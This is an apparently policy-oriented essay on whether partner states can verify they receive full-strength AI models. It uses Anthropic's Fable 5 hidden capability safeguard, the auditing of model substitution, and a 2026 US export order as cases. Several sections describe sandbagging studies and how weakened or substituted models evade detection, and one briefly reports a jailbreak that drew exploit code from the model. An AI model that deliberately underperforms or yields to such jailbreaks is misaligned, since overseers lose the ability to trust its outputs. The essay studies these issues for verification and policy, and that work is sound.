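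Test results could change greatly depending on whether refused questions are passed to another model or counted as failures. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores calculated both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus answered the refused questions, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A government that relied on the overall figure would have missed a severe restriction on science questions.

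Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and published a blended score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the filters were triggered on about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic required all prompts and outputs to be retained for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

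Any such score can also become outdated because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the company updated the biology classifier on its own services on 6 August 2026, and that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow. For a time, the filters on a model of the same name therefore depended on which company the customer bought it from. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an attached document can cause a fallback even when the user's question is innocent.

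### Weakening the model's answers without notice

A filter that secretly sends requests to a different model still leaves a trace, because that model may have its own style and speed. A provider can avoid this by keeping the main model and making it perform worse on chosen subjects. The customer gets a fluent, relevant answer from the expected model, but a worse one than the model could have given. An engineer who receives a design for a slow chip has no obvious reason to blame the provider, since the best models also produce such designs.

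The original system card for Fable 5 described a safeguard that would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests for help with developing frontier language models and would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic's examples of such work were the software for the first stage of training, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an online post from the day after the launch, preserves the passage in full.

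Anthropic named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding instructions that the user does not see. Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights that alter the model's behaviour and leaves most of the original weights unchanged. Several press accounts confused the hidden safeguard with the visible filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026), for example, described Anthropic as quietly routing these requests to Opus 4.8, but the original passage ruled out a switch to another model.

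Making the model worse without obvious side effects took some work. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which Anthropic recorded because it monitors its models for signs of distress. The released version showed no more of those signs than the unrestricted model. Anthropic was not testing whether customers would notice, but a user would probably have found the prototypes more suspicious than the released version.

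Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi noted that many people on social media confidently claimed the true rate must have been much higher. The Next Web reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis believed the model had degraded its own work on running AI models efficiently. Only Anthropic knew which requests it had flagged, so outsiders could confirm neither its estimate nor these complaints.

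### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In the system card, Anthropic justified the restriction mainly on safety grounds. It worried that its model would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a contract does little to stop people who are willing to break it.

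These arguments support a restriction, but they don't justify keeping it secret. Anthropic gave its reason for secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement that Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced on his blog on 11 June. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed the company to release the model quickly with few false alarms. Part of this explanation had already appeared as a guess in the post on silent safeguards. Automated methods for getting round a filter send many slightly different requests and learn from each refusal, so they learn little from a model that is only somewhat worse.

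The argument has some force, but it applies equally to cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic told users about every fallback. The post questioned why the company had not kept those fallbacks silent too, if silence was more secure.

Researchers objected within hours of the release. Goldman quoted Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, calling the loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Many critics did not object to the announced filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and objected only to the hidden safeguard.

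The post on silent safeguards argued that secrecy makes errors harder to correct. When users can see that a filter has wrongly stopped them, they complain and the company corrects it. They cannot report a mistake they do not know about, and the restricted area could grow without anyone outside noticing. The post also called the announcement misleading, because it promised that users would be informed whenever one of the three visible filters caused a fallback but did not mention the hidden safeguard. That safeguard appeared only in the introduction to the 319-page system card. Someone who read only the announcement would reasonably have believed that Fable 5 always disclosed its limits.

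thezvi defended Anthropic's right to keep competitors from using its model, and pointed out that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects in ways that users cannot see. He nevertheless thought the secrecy a serious mistake. In his view, openly downgrading 0.3% of requests would do less harm than secretly weakening 0.03% and leaving a much larger group to wonder about every odd answer.

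### The reversal

Anthropic changed the policy within about two days. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Under the new policy, flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false alarms, because it would have to flag a wider range of requests to withstand probing.

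Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its help page still lists a narrow set of frontier development tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design, among the requests that may fall back. By September 2026, the company said this category had one of its lowest false alarm rates. If that is right, secrecy mostly let the company release earlier, and a disclosed filter could become precise with a few months' work.

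On 11 June, Anthropic also rewrote the relevant passage of the system card. The changelog records that an earlier version described different safeguards, and a later section still mentions that those safeguards altered the model's capabilities while it was running. But the sentence saying that users would not see the safeguards now exists only in copies other people kept. A partner that relies on a provider's documentation should keep its own dated copies.

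### From a company's customers to a partner state

The Fable 5 episode shows that a provider can weaken a model on general sale in a chosen subject without telling users when it does so. It was not hollow compliance by a state, because no government is reported to have ordered the safeguard and its target was not a partner state. thezvi wrote that Anthropic had described foreign adversaries as the main target, and The Next Web took the restrictions to be aimed at Chinese AI laboratories. Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reports that developers there routinely got around the ban, but that Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan expected Fable 5's restrictions to be much harder to evade.

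The safeguard, however, applied by subject, not by nationality. It would have covered a friendly country's national laboratory that asked Fable 5 for help training its own frontier model, which is the work a partner would have to do to stop depending on the leading power. A leading power that wanted to keep its partners dependent could restrict the same subject for everyone and cite safety, without ever singling out a country.

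The public learned of the safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it. Researchers then looked for signs of it in their own work, but they already knew which subject to examine. In the comments under the post on silent safeguards, one reader predicted that Chinese developers would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers. Another doubted this because the developers had never seen the model's unrestricted work on the same problems to compare. A partner state would usually lack that comparison too.

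A government that ordered a secretly weakened version would need the provider to help and the staff who built it to keep quiet. Some of them might talk, as Crypto AG's former head of research did. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, publicly criticised the Fable 5 policy after leaving the company. But a model weakened for one foreign ministry, like the launchers altered only for Ukraine, would have few users who could notice the change. The absence of a confirmed case between states is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

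## Can a partner test whether it has the full-strength model?

A partner can test whether a service runs the model it names and whether that model performs as well as the provider claims. The partner's own tests alone cannot show whether the leading power keeps a better model for itself. "Full-strength" may refer to the model's identity, its performance or whether it is the best the leading power has, and a service can pass one check and fail another. In the first days of Fable 5, for example, customers were using the named model while Anthropic weakened its answers on one subject.

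Every such test is a comparison, so its value depends on what the partner can compare the service with. The best standard is a trustworthy copy of the full-strength model's weights. A partner can download the weights of an open model such as Meta's Llama, but not those of a closed model such as Claude.

### Which model is answering?

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each at random with probabilities that depend on its weights. Two copies of a model can therefore answer the same prompt differently, but over many attempts they give each answer about equally often. A tester who has the weights can run a reference copy privately, collect answers from it and from the suspect service, and check whether both sets could have come from the same model.

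Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They asked for ten continuations, each of up to 50 tokens, of 25 short passages from Wikipedia. They then compared the answers in pairs and counted the positions where both had the same token. If S is the average number of matches between two answers to the same prompt, the test calculates

D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

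When both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and D is close to zero. When the sets come from different models, D is larger. To set a threshold, the researchers repeatedly calculated D for two sets that both came from the reference copy. They raised an alarm only if the service's D was higher than 95% of those values.

The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% across a range of alterations, though it was much lower against the mildest compression. The test also detected small amounts of extra training. After brief training on programming examples, a model continued the Wikipedia passages differently enough for the researchers to notice. A provider that retrained a model to be bad at one subject might therefore also change its answers on others. Those other answers would not change if the provider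 altered the model only while handling requests it had flagged.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Llama models. Eleven of the services differed from the weights Meta published, and some differed more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove fraud, or even lower quality, since its size correlated only moderately with the loss of accuracy on a programming test.

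These companies had no particular reason to expect an audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined providers that try to avoid detection. When a provider sent only 20% of requests to a compressed version, the equality test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is also how often it wrongly flags an honest provider. Software trained to tell compressed models' text from the originals' was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family name at most, and a hidden instruction could usually change the answer. Standard benchmarks barely separated the versions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a broad knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.84%.

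The strongest method that Cai and colleagues tried compares log probabilities, which some services return to show how likely the model considered each token, with those from the reference copy. Differences in hardware and software make the match inexact, and a provider can defeat the method by not returning the log probabilities. The researchers concluded that no software test reliably catches a determined provider.

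Later work has improved on this. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the problem that honest providers also differ from one another in their randomness settings, how much they penalise repetition and the instructions they add. When the company adjusted two older tests, including the one from 2024, to tolerate such differences, neither had any power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

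The company's own test uses the reference copy to score how surprising each answer is. A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the reference copy gave it. For each answer, the test adds up how far the tokens' surprise exceeds its expected value and divides the total by its standard deviation. An unusual but honest setting shifts all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for any shift common to the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above three and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

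The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services. With 200 requests, 10% of which went to another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. It almost entirely missed one substitute for Qwen, the model's previous release as served on its developer's own platform. In ordinary use, the test never caught this substitute when it handled 10% of requests, even with 400 requests, and caught it only 7% of the time when it handled 25%. This gap matters to a partner because a provider that wanted to cut quality discreetly might well choose the previous release. The company that reports these results also developed the test.

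The simulated cheating in this study affected requests at random. If a filter diverted only biology questions, a tester who asked none would miss it, however good the statistical test.

### Testing a closed model

A partner without the weights needs something else to compare the model against. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the developer's official service to check relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. Their test repeatedly asks simple questions with a limited choice of answers, such as picking a number from a list, because models differ in which answers they tend to give. With five such questions and 250 requests, they could usually tell apart any two of 16 models, including closed ones. For the four models whose costs they estimated, an audit cost less than five cents.

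Dishonest reselling does occur. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, many by researchers in places where the official services are unavailable. They examined three of the resellers, and 11 of the 24 models on offer failed an identity test. Two resellers' "GPT-5" gave answers most like those of a small open model, GLM-4-9B. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a match is strong evidence but not proof. In a trial with known substitutes, their identity test missed 5% of them and the 2024 equality test missed 18.67%.

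Comparing a partner's model with the official service is a valid test only if the official service provides the model it claims to. Miao and colleagues assume that it does, which is reasonable when the suspect is a reseller. A partner that suspects the developer or its government has reason to doubt the official service too.

The same method could still partly test a pledge of "the same service as our own citizens". A partner's embassy could buy an ordinary subscription in the leading power's capital and compare the answers with those that the partner's ministries receive at home. A difference would suggest that the provider treats the ministries worse than domestic customers, although different settings can also produce one. The comparison would not expose a weakness that the provider applied to everybody, like the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, and a provider that recognised the embassy's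 account could give it the same service as the ministries.

A partner can also check whether a service has changed over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months, which identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduced a method that needs only the text of the answers and applied it to 131 services. Either method could warn a ministry that its supplier had altered a model after the ministry approved it, but would not identify the reason for the change. Neither would detect that the provider had weakened the model before the partner's first measurement, because the weakness would be part of the baseline.

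### How many tasks a quality test needs

Confirming a model's identity does not necessarily confirm its quality. Zhang and colleagues examined three resellers offering "Gemini 2.5 Flash", and the identity test matched all three to the right model. On a set of medical exam questions, however, Google's official service scored 83.82% and the resellers about 37%. The researchers could not establish why. A substitute model can also do well on the test that a partner happens to choose. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It scored 42.93% on graduate-level science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, but on competition mathematics it scored 3.33% and the real model 14.44%.

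Small losses of quality are harder to tell from chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general formula for how many questions a test needs. The answer depends on how small a loss the tester wants to detect and how often the tester will accept a mistake. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, with a known normal pass rate p₀ and a suspected lower rate p₁, the standard calculation is

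n = [(a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here a and b depend on the tester's tolerance for error. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider and wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one, a is 1.645 and b is 0.842.

Suppose also that the full-strength model passes 80% of a partner's tasks, and the partner fears that its own copy passes only 75%. The formula gives about 420 tasks, which a ministry could assemble. But suppose the provider has weakened the model by five points only on requests about vaccine design, which make up 1% of the partner's requests. The average over all requests then falls from 80% to 79.95%, and the partner would need about 4 million tasks to detect the drop.

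| What the partner tests | Share of tasks on the weakened subject | Fall in the average | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine design only | 100% | 5 points | about 420 |
| A mixture with many vaccine tasks | 10% | 0.5 points | about 40,000 |
| Its ordinary mix of requests | 1% | 0.05 points | about 4 million |

A weakness that affects a hundredth of requests takes about 10,000 times as many tasks to detect as one that affects all of them, because the number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share affected. A partner that suspects a weakness in vaccine design can test only vaccine design, which brings the number back to about 420. Suspecting the right area therefore helps more than a larger budget, and even a large general benchmark is a poor way to look for a narrow weakness.

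If the partner does not know which subject to suspect, it can test several. With 20 subjects and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the provider were honest. Keeping the overall risk at about 5% requires a stricter threshold for each subject, which raises the number of tasks to nearly 900 per subject, or about 18,000 altogether. That is expensive but possible for a government, but the tests can detect the weakening only if the weakened subject is on the partner's list. A partner would probably list biology and cybersecurity. It might not think of software for training AI models, which was the subject of the safeguard in Fable 5.

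These figures assume that the partner knows an undamaged model would pass 80% of the tasks. If it has to measure a second service to find out, it needs about twice as many tasks on each of the two. A partner with few good questions can detect smaller differences by asking the model each one several times. In the worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing such calculations before commissioning a test, and adding a margin because the estimates used are uncertain.

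Looking for individual suspicious answers takes fewer questions than comparing averages. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates the number of questions needed as m = ln(1/δ)/(εq), where ε is the share of answers that come from the substitute model, q is the probability that each of those answers shows a detectable sign, and 1 − δ is the tester's chance of seeing at least one sign. In an experiment with a small model running at a quarter of its normal numerical precision, q was 0.42 for the best kind of question. If 10% of the answers came from such a substitute, a tester would need about 72 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a sign.

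The same formula gives about 710 questions at 1% and about 24,000 at 0.03%, the share of traffic that Anthropic estimated for its hidden safeguard. These numbers are minimums, because honest answers sometimes look suspicious too. With a poorly chosen kind of question, q fell to 0.06, hardly above the false alarm rate of about 0.05. The method also depends on knowing what a suspicious answer looks like, which is difficult when the answer is a competent but mediocre vaccine design.

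Writing the tasks may be harder than running them. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but are weak evidence of whether a model can help design a chip or a vaccine, and few people can judge work on such designs well. The partner must also keep its tasks secret, because a provider could recognise known test questions and send them to the full model while sending ordinary requests to a cheaper one, as Cai and colleagues describe. A partner using a hosted service reveals its questions by asking them, so it would be wise to disguise tests as everyday work and replace them regularly.

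Even a well-designed test will sometimes wrongly indicate that an honest provider has supplied a weakened model. If a ministry ran one test a month with a 5% risk of false alarm, it would get one false alarm every 20 months on average. It would have to repeat the test with fresh tasks before making a diplomatic complaint. The leading power could still blame a software fault or an overcautious safety filter, and might be right.

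### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Researchers say a model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability. They worry mostly that future models will hide dangerous skills from safety testers, but a partner who suspects that the provider has made the model hold back faces a similar problem. Both the testers and the partner have to tell apart a model that cannot do a task and one that can but does not.

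The most direct evidence comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests. A second team had to identify the weakened models without knowing how the first had made them. The second team had the weights of all five models, a weaker model known to be honest, and 160 hours of working time.

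The testers judged only one of the five models correctly. They wrongly suspected all three honest models and were confident that one of the two weakened models was the only one fit for use. In a second round, they had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and they judged two of five correctly, which is worse than guessing. Reading the models' answers and varying the instructions had led to many false suspicions, partly because the first team had given some honest models odd habits as a distraction.

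Training both weakened models on a single correct answer to a question from the test did restore their full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement doesn't prove that a model was weakened. A partner that has the weights may not need proof, though, because it could try to restore any hidden ability by training the model on a few good examples from each subject it cares about.

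A partner with only hosted access would not normally have this option. The technique also cannot restore skills the model never had, such as chip design if a leading power left it out of the training. Taylor and colleagues know of no reliable way to verify that a model has truly lost an ability. They also warn that artificially weakened models may be easier to restore than ones that deliberately underperform without being made to. The contest involved only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of investigators, so it cannot show how often such searches would succeed.

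The contest rules also barred the investigators from identifying the original models the five came from, because comparing each with its original would have made the task too easy. A partner can't make that comparison either if the leading power has never released the undamaged version.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for signs of holding back in the pattern of a model's answers, using a method from school examinations. They estimated how difficult each question was in eight sets of safety questions, based on the answers of up to 192 models. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones is suspicious even if its total score is normal, just as a pupil would be. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every question and sometimes only on one subject or when a particular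 phrase appeared. The check caught at least 80% of the cases where the caution was selective, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models.

This is encouraging for a partner, because a provider that weakened one subject would create the same kind of uneven pattern, and the check needs neither the weights nor an earlier record of the model. The check did much worse when the instruction applied to every question, missing most cases under two of the three wordings. A model that has changed evenly looks like an ordinary model of a different standard, so the tester needs an earlier measurement for comparison. The experiment tested how readily models refused harmful requests, and it is uncertain whether the check would work as well on skill in engineering or biology.

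Clinical psychologists can test for exaggerated memory problems by asking patients which of two pictures they saw. Patients who truly cannot remember will be right about half the time by chance, so anyone who scores far below half must know the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models that were instructed to do badly. The models tended to choose answers in a particular position in the list rather than avoid the correct ones, so they did not show the very low scores that expose human fakers. This was a pilot study, and larger models may behave differently.

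### The better model that the partner never sees

Even if a partner has the weights, confirms every score the provider published and finds no subject in which its copy is weak, testing that copy cannot reveal whether the leading power's agencies use a stronger model. Attestation, a technical proof that a stated model is running unaltered, would not help either, because the stated model may be running exactly as promised.

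Comparing its model with rival developers' models gives a partner only a lower bound on how strong the best existing model is. If another country's model is better, the partner knows that it lacks the best available. Even if its own model beats every rival on the market, the leading power may still have a better one in reserve.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced programming or research skills for their own use. The researchers' main reasons were that selling such a model would help competitors, and that a company's limited computing power might earn more by speeding up its own research. One participant thought companies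 would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its output. A partner that bought one of these would have a real, undamaged and correctly named product that was weaker than the original.

Others in the study disagreed. Companies need revenue and investors, and keeping a finished model off the market is expensive while rivals are selling theirs. Ten participants mentioned financial pressure of this kind. Only 25 of the 182 invited researchers took part, so the figures are a better indication of what insiders consider plausible than of what will happen.

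Outsiders have few ways to check whether a model is full-strength. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether companies assess the systems they use internally in the same way as those they release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to judge. Internal models also affect what partners receive later. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a company that uses its best system to speed up its own research decides in private which public models will exist and when. A partner could therefore fall further behind even if every model it received was as good as the provider claimed.

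Government testing institutes sometimes see models before release, but they have reasons not to tell other governments what they learn. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, put access to unreleased models, pre-release test results and model weights in a "high trust" category. She argued that the British and American institutes should not share these by default with their counterparts in an international network, though they might share some with particular allies. Leaks could help competitors, and companies might stop cooperating with an institute that could not keep their secrets. These reasons are sensible, but they leave most partners without even second-hand knowledge of the best models. Early access also depends on continued goodwill, and the British institute has had its own access interrupted.

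A partner may still learn that a better model exists. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected insiders to leak important advances, and thought that companies' tendency to boast would make secrecy harder. But the partner would seldom learn from a leak or a boast how much stronger the model is, on which subjects, or whether the leading power's own ministries are using it.

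## What happens when hosted access is switched off?

A partner can lose access to a hosted model on the same day it tests the model and finds it as good as promised. Customers of Anthropic's two newest models lost access on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, when the American government ordered the company to block foreign users. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it shut out everyone, including Americans. The episode shows how easily a government can revoke access, but it does not prove bad faith, because there is no public record of the United States promising any partner assured access to these models.

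### Who can stop a hosted model

A request to a hosted model passes through several organisations, and any of them can block it. The developer can close a customer's account, stop serving a country or retire the model. Many customers buy the model through a cloud company, which can suspend them under its own rules. The government with authority over either company can order it to do any of these things. A ministry that uses the model through a contractor's software also depends on the contractor's account.

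These organisations need not act together. When Anthropic reopened access to Fable 5, it gave 1 July as the date for its own services and promised only that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow "as quickly as possible" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Two ministries using the model through different providers could therefore have regained access on different days.

When access ends, the customer's software receives an error message instead of an answer. If its developers have set it up to try another model, it switches to that one; otherwise it stops. Some customers may not know that they depend on the model. After the June order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, in The National Law Review, advised companies to search their internal tools and customer systems for hidden links to it. Some software moves to a provider's latest model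 automatically, so an office could have been using Fable 5 without ever choosing it.

Contracts give little protection against a government order. A customer may be able to claim money from a supplier that fails through its own fault, but contracts commonly excuse suppliers that fail because they are obeying the law.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before anyone else. Participation was voluntary, but the government classified the threshold for which models qualify, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

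At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere, use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

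The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality while they were using the service. It disabled both models for all customers but kept its older models, including Opus 4.8, running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The next day, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

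On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's representatives met Commerce officials and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, in Washington. By then more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, some of them at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to drop the restrictions, because defenders were using the models to find and fix software flaws. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives told Lutnick in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) that he appeared to have made "a significant new application" of export control powers.

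Lutnick partly relented on Friday 26 June. He told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Because the exemption applied to whole organisations, Anthropic no longer had to check each person's nationality, the problem that had caused the shutdown. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

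| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 for chosen American organisations | Mythos 5 for foreign partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off | Off |
| 26 June | Off for everyone | On | Off |
| 1 July | On worldwide | On | Anthropic still seeking government agreement |

The last column matters most to a partner state. Before the order, Anthropic had announced access to Mythos for organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in health care, power and water. The end of the controls did not by itself give these partners Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which of them could have it.

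In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also reserved "the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Days later, after the restrictions were lifted, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access whenever it thought this appropriate.

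As the dispute ended, Anthropic promised designated American government agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised staff to help test those models, computing power for government research, and prompt warnings about misuse. Foreign customers had lost the same service, but these commitments gave their governments no comparable role.

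### What the government feared

Lutnick's letter of 12 June gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. The fullest public account is Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

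Anthropic repeated the demonstration on eight other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it claims blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the restored service was slightly less useful to some customers than before.

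Whether the order made sense depends partly on how a government should decide that a model is too dangerous to export. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguished two approaches. A government can restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that other tools don't already allow, or it can restrict any model that has a sensitive capability, whatever else is on the market. Anthropic had a strong case under the first approach, if its comparison with the eight models was sound. The argument for the second, stricter approach is that nobody can recall a capability after it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

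The stricter rule does not fully explain what happened in June either, because the government left rival models on sale that, by Anthropic's account, could do the same thing. Hoefer mentioned another possible reason. Some reporting suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. That account came from a single source, and Anthropic said the government never raised the matter. At least one security researcher who saw the underlying work denied that it was a jailbreak and described it as defensive research.

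A political motive is also possible. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Critics could reasonably wonder whether the government would have treated a friendlier company the same way. But officials also pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of approved partners. That makes hostility towards one company a less convincing explanation, though it doesn't make foreign customers' access any more secure.

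The law, like the motive, was unclear. When someone abroad uses Fable 5, only questions and answers cross the border, and Reddie considered it unsettled whether this kind of remote use counts as an export. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the export laws unprecedented. Anthropic complied within hours, before any judge could have considered the matter, so even a partner that was right about the law could spend weeks without the model.

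### Allies and "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access to advanced models with the Americans, mainly Lutnick. The proposal was to give access to selected "trusted partners", according to three diplomatic sources cited in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One said the partners could be countries or companies.

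A partner state would want to know whether the list names countries or companies. If it names countries, every ministry and hospital in an admitted country has the same standing. If it names companies, Washington can choose individual users inside an allied state, and that state's government may not be one of them. Lutnick's list of 26 June named individual organisations, all of them American. At the summit, leaders met the heads of the AI companies, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive and the meeting reached no conclusion.

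Reports conflict on whether Britain asked for an exemption. The Telegraph reported, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, that Sir Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House, and that a source close to Trump gave a British exemption "zero chance". The Next Web also described British hospitals and financial firms losing tools that they had built into their work. They can hardly have come to depend much on Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. An order against a model that a health service had used for two years would do much more harm.

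Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, treated the shutdown as a problem of dependence. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he told reporters on 14 June, but he said countries would be doing something wrong if they did not learn from it and diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). At the summit he compared the episode to the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions turned out to depend on the same faulty models of risk. The United Arab Emirates asked for a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that the process should include trusted partners so that both sides applied similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

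In the last full week of June, the European Union joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI requires, even though EU members still had no access to either model. Membership is not known to have come with any guarantee of access to American models. On 1 July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and noted that the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect*, signatories of the partnership's November 2026 declaration agreed to protect sensitive AI technology from theft and to set up working groups on weaknesses in the supply chain. The reported terms did not include a guarantee of access to models.

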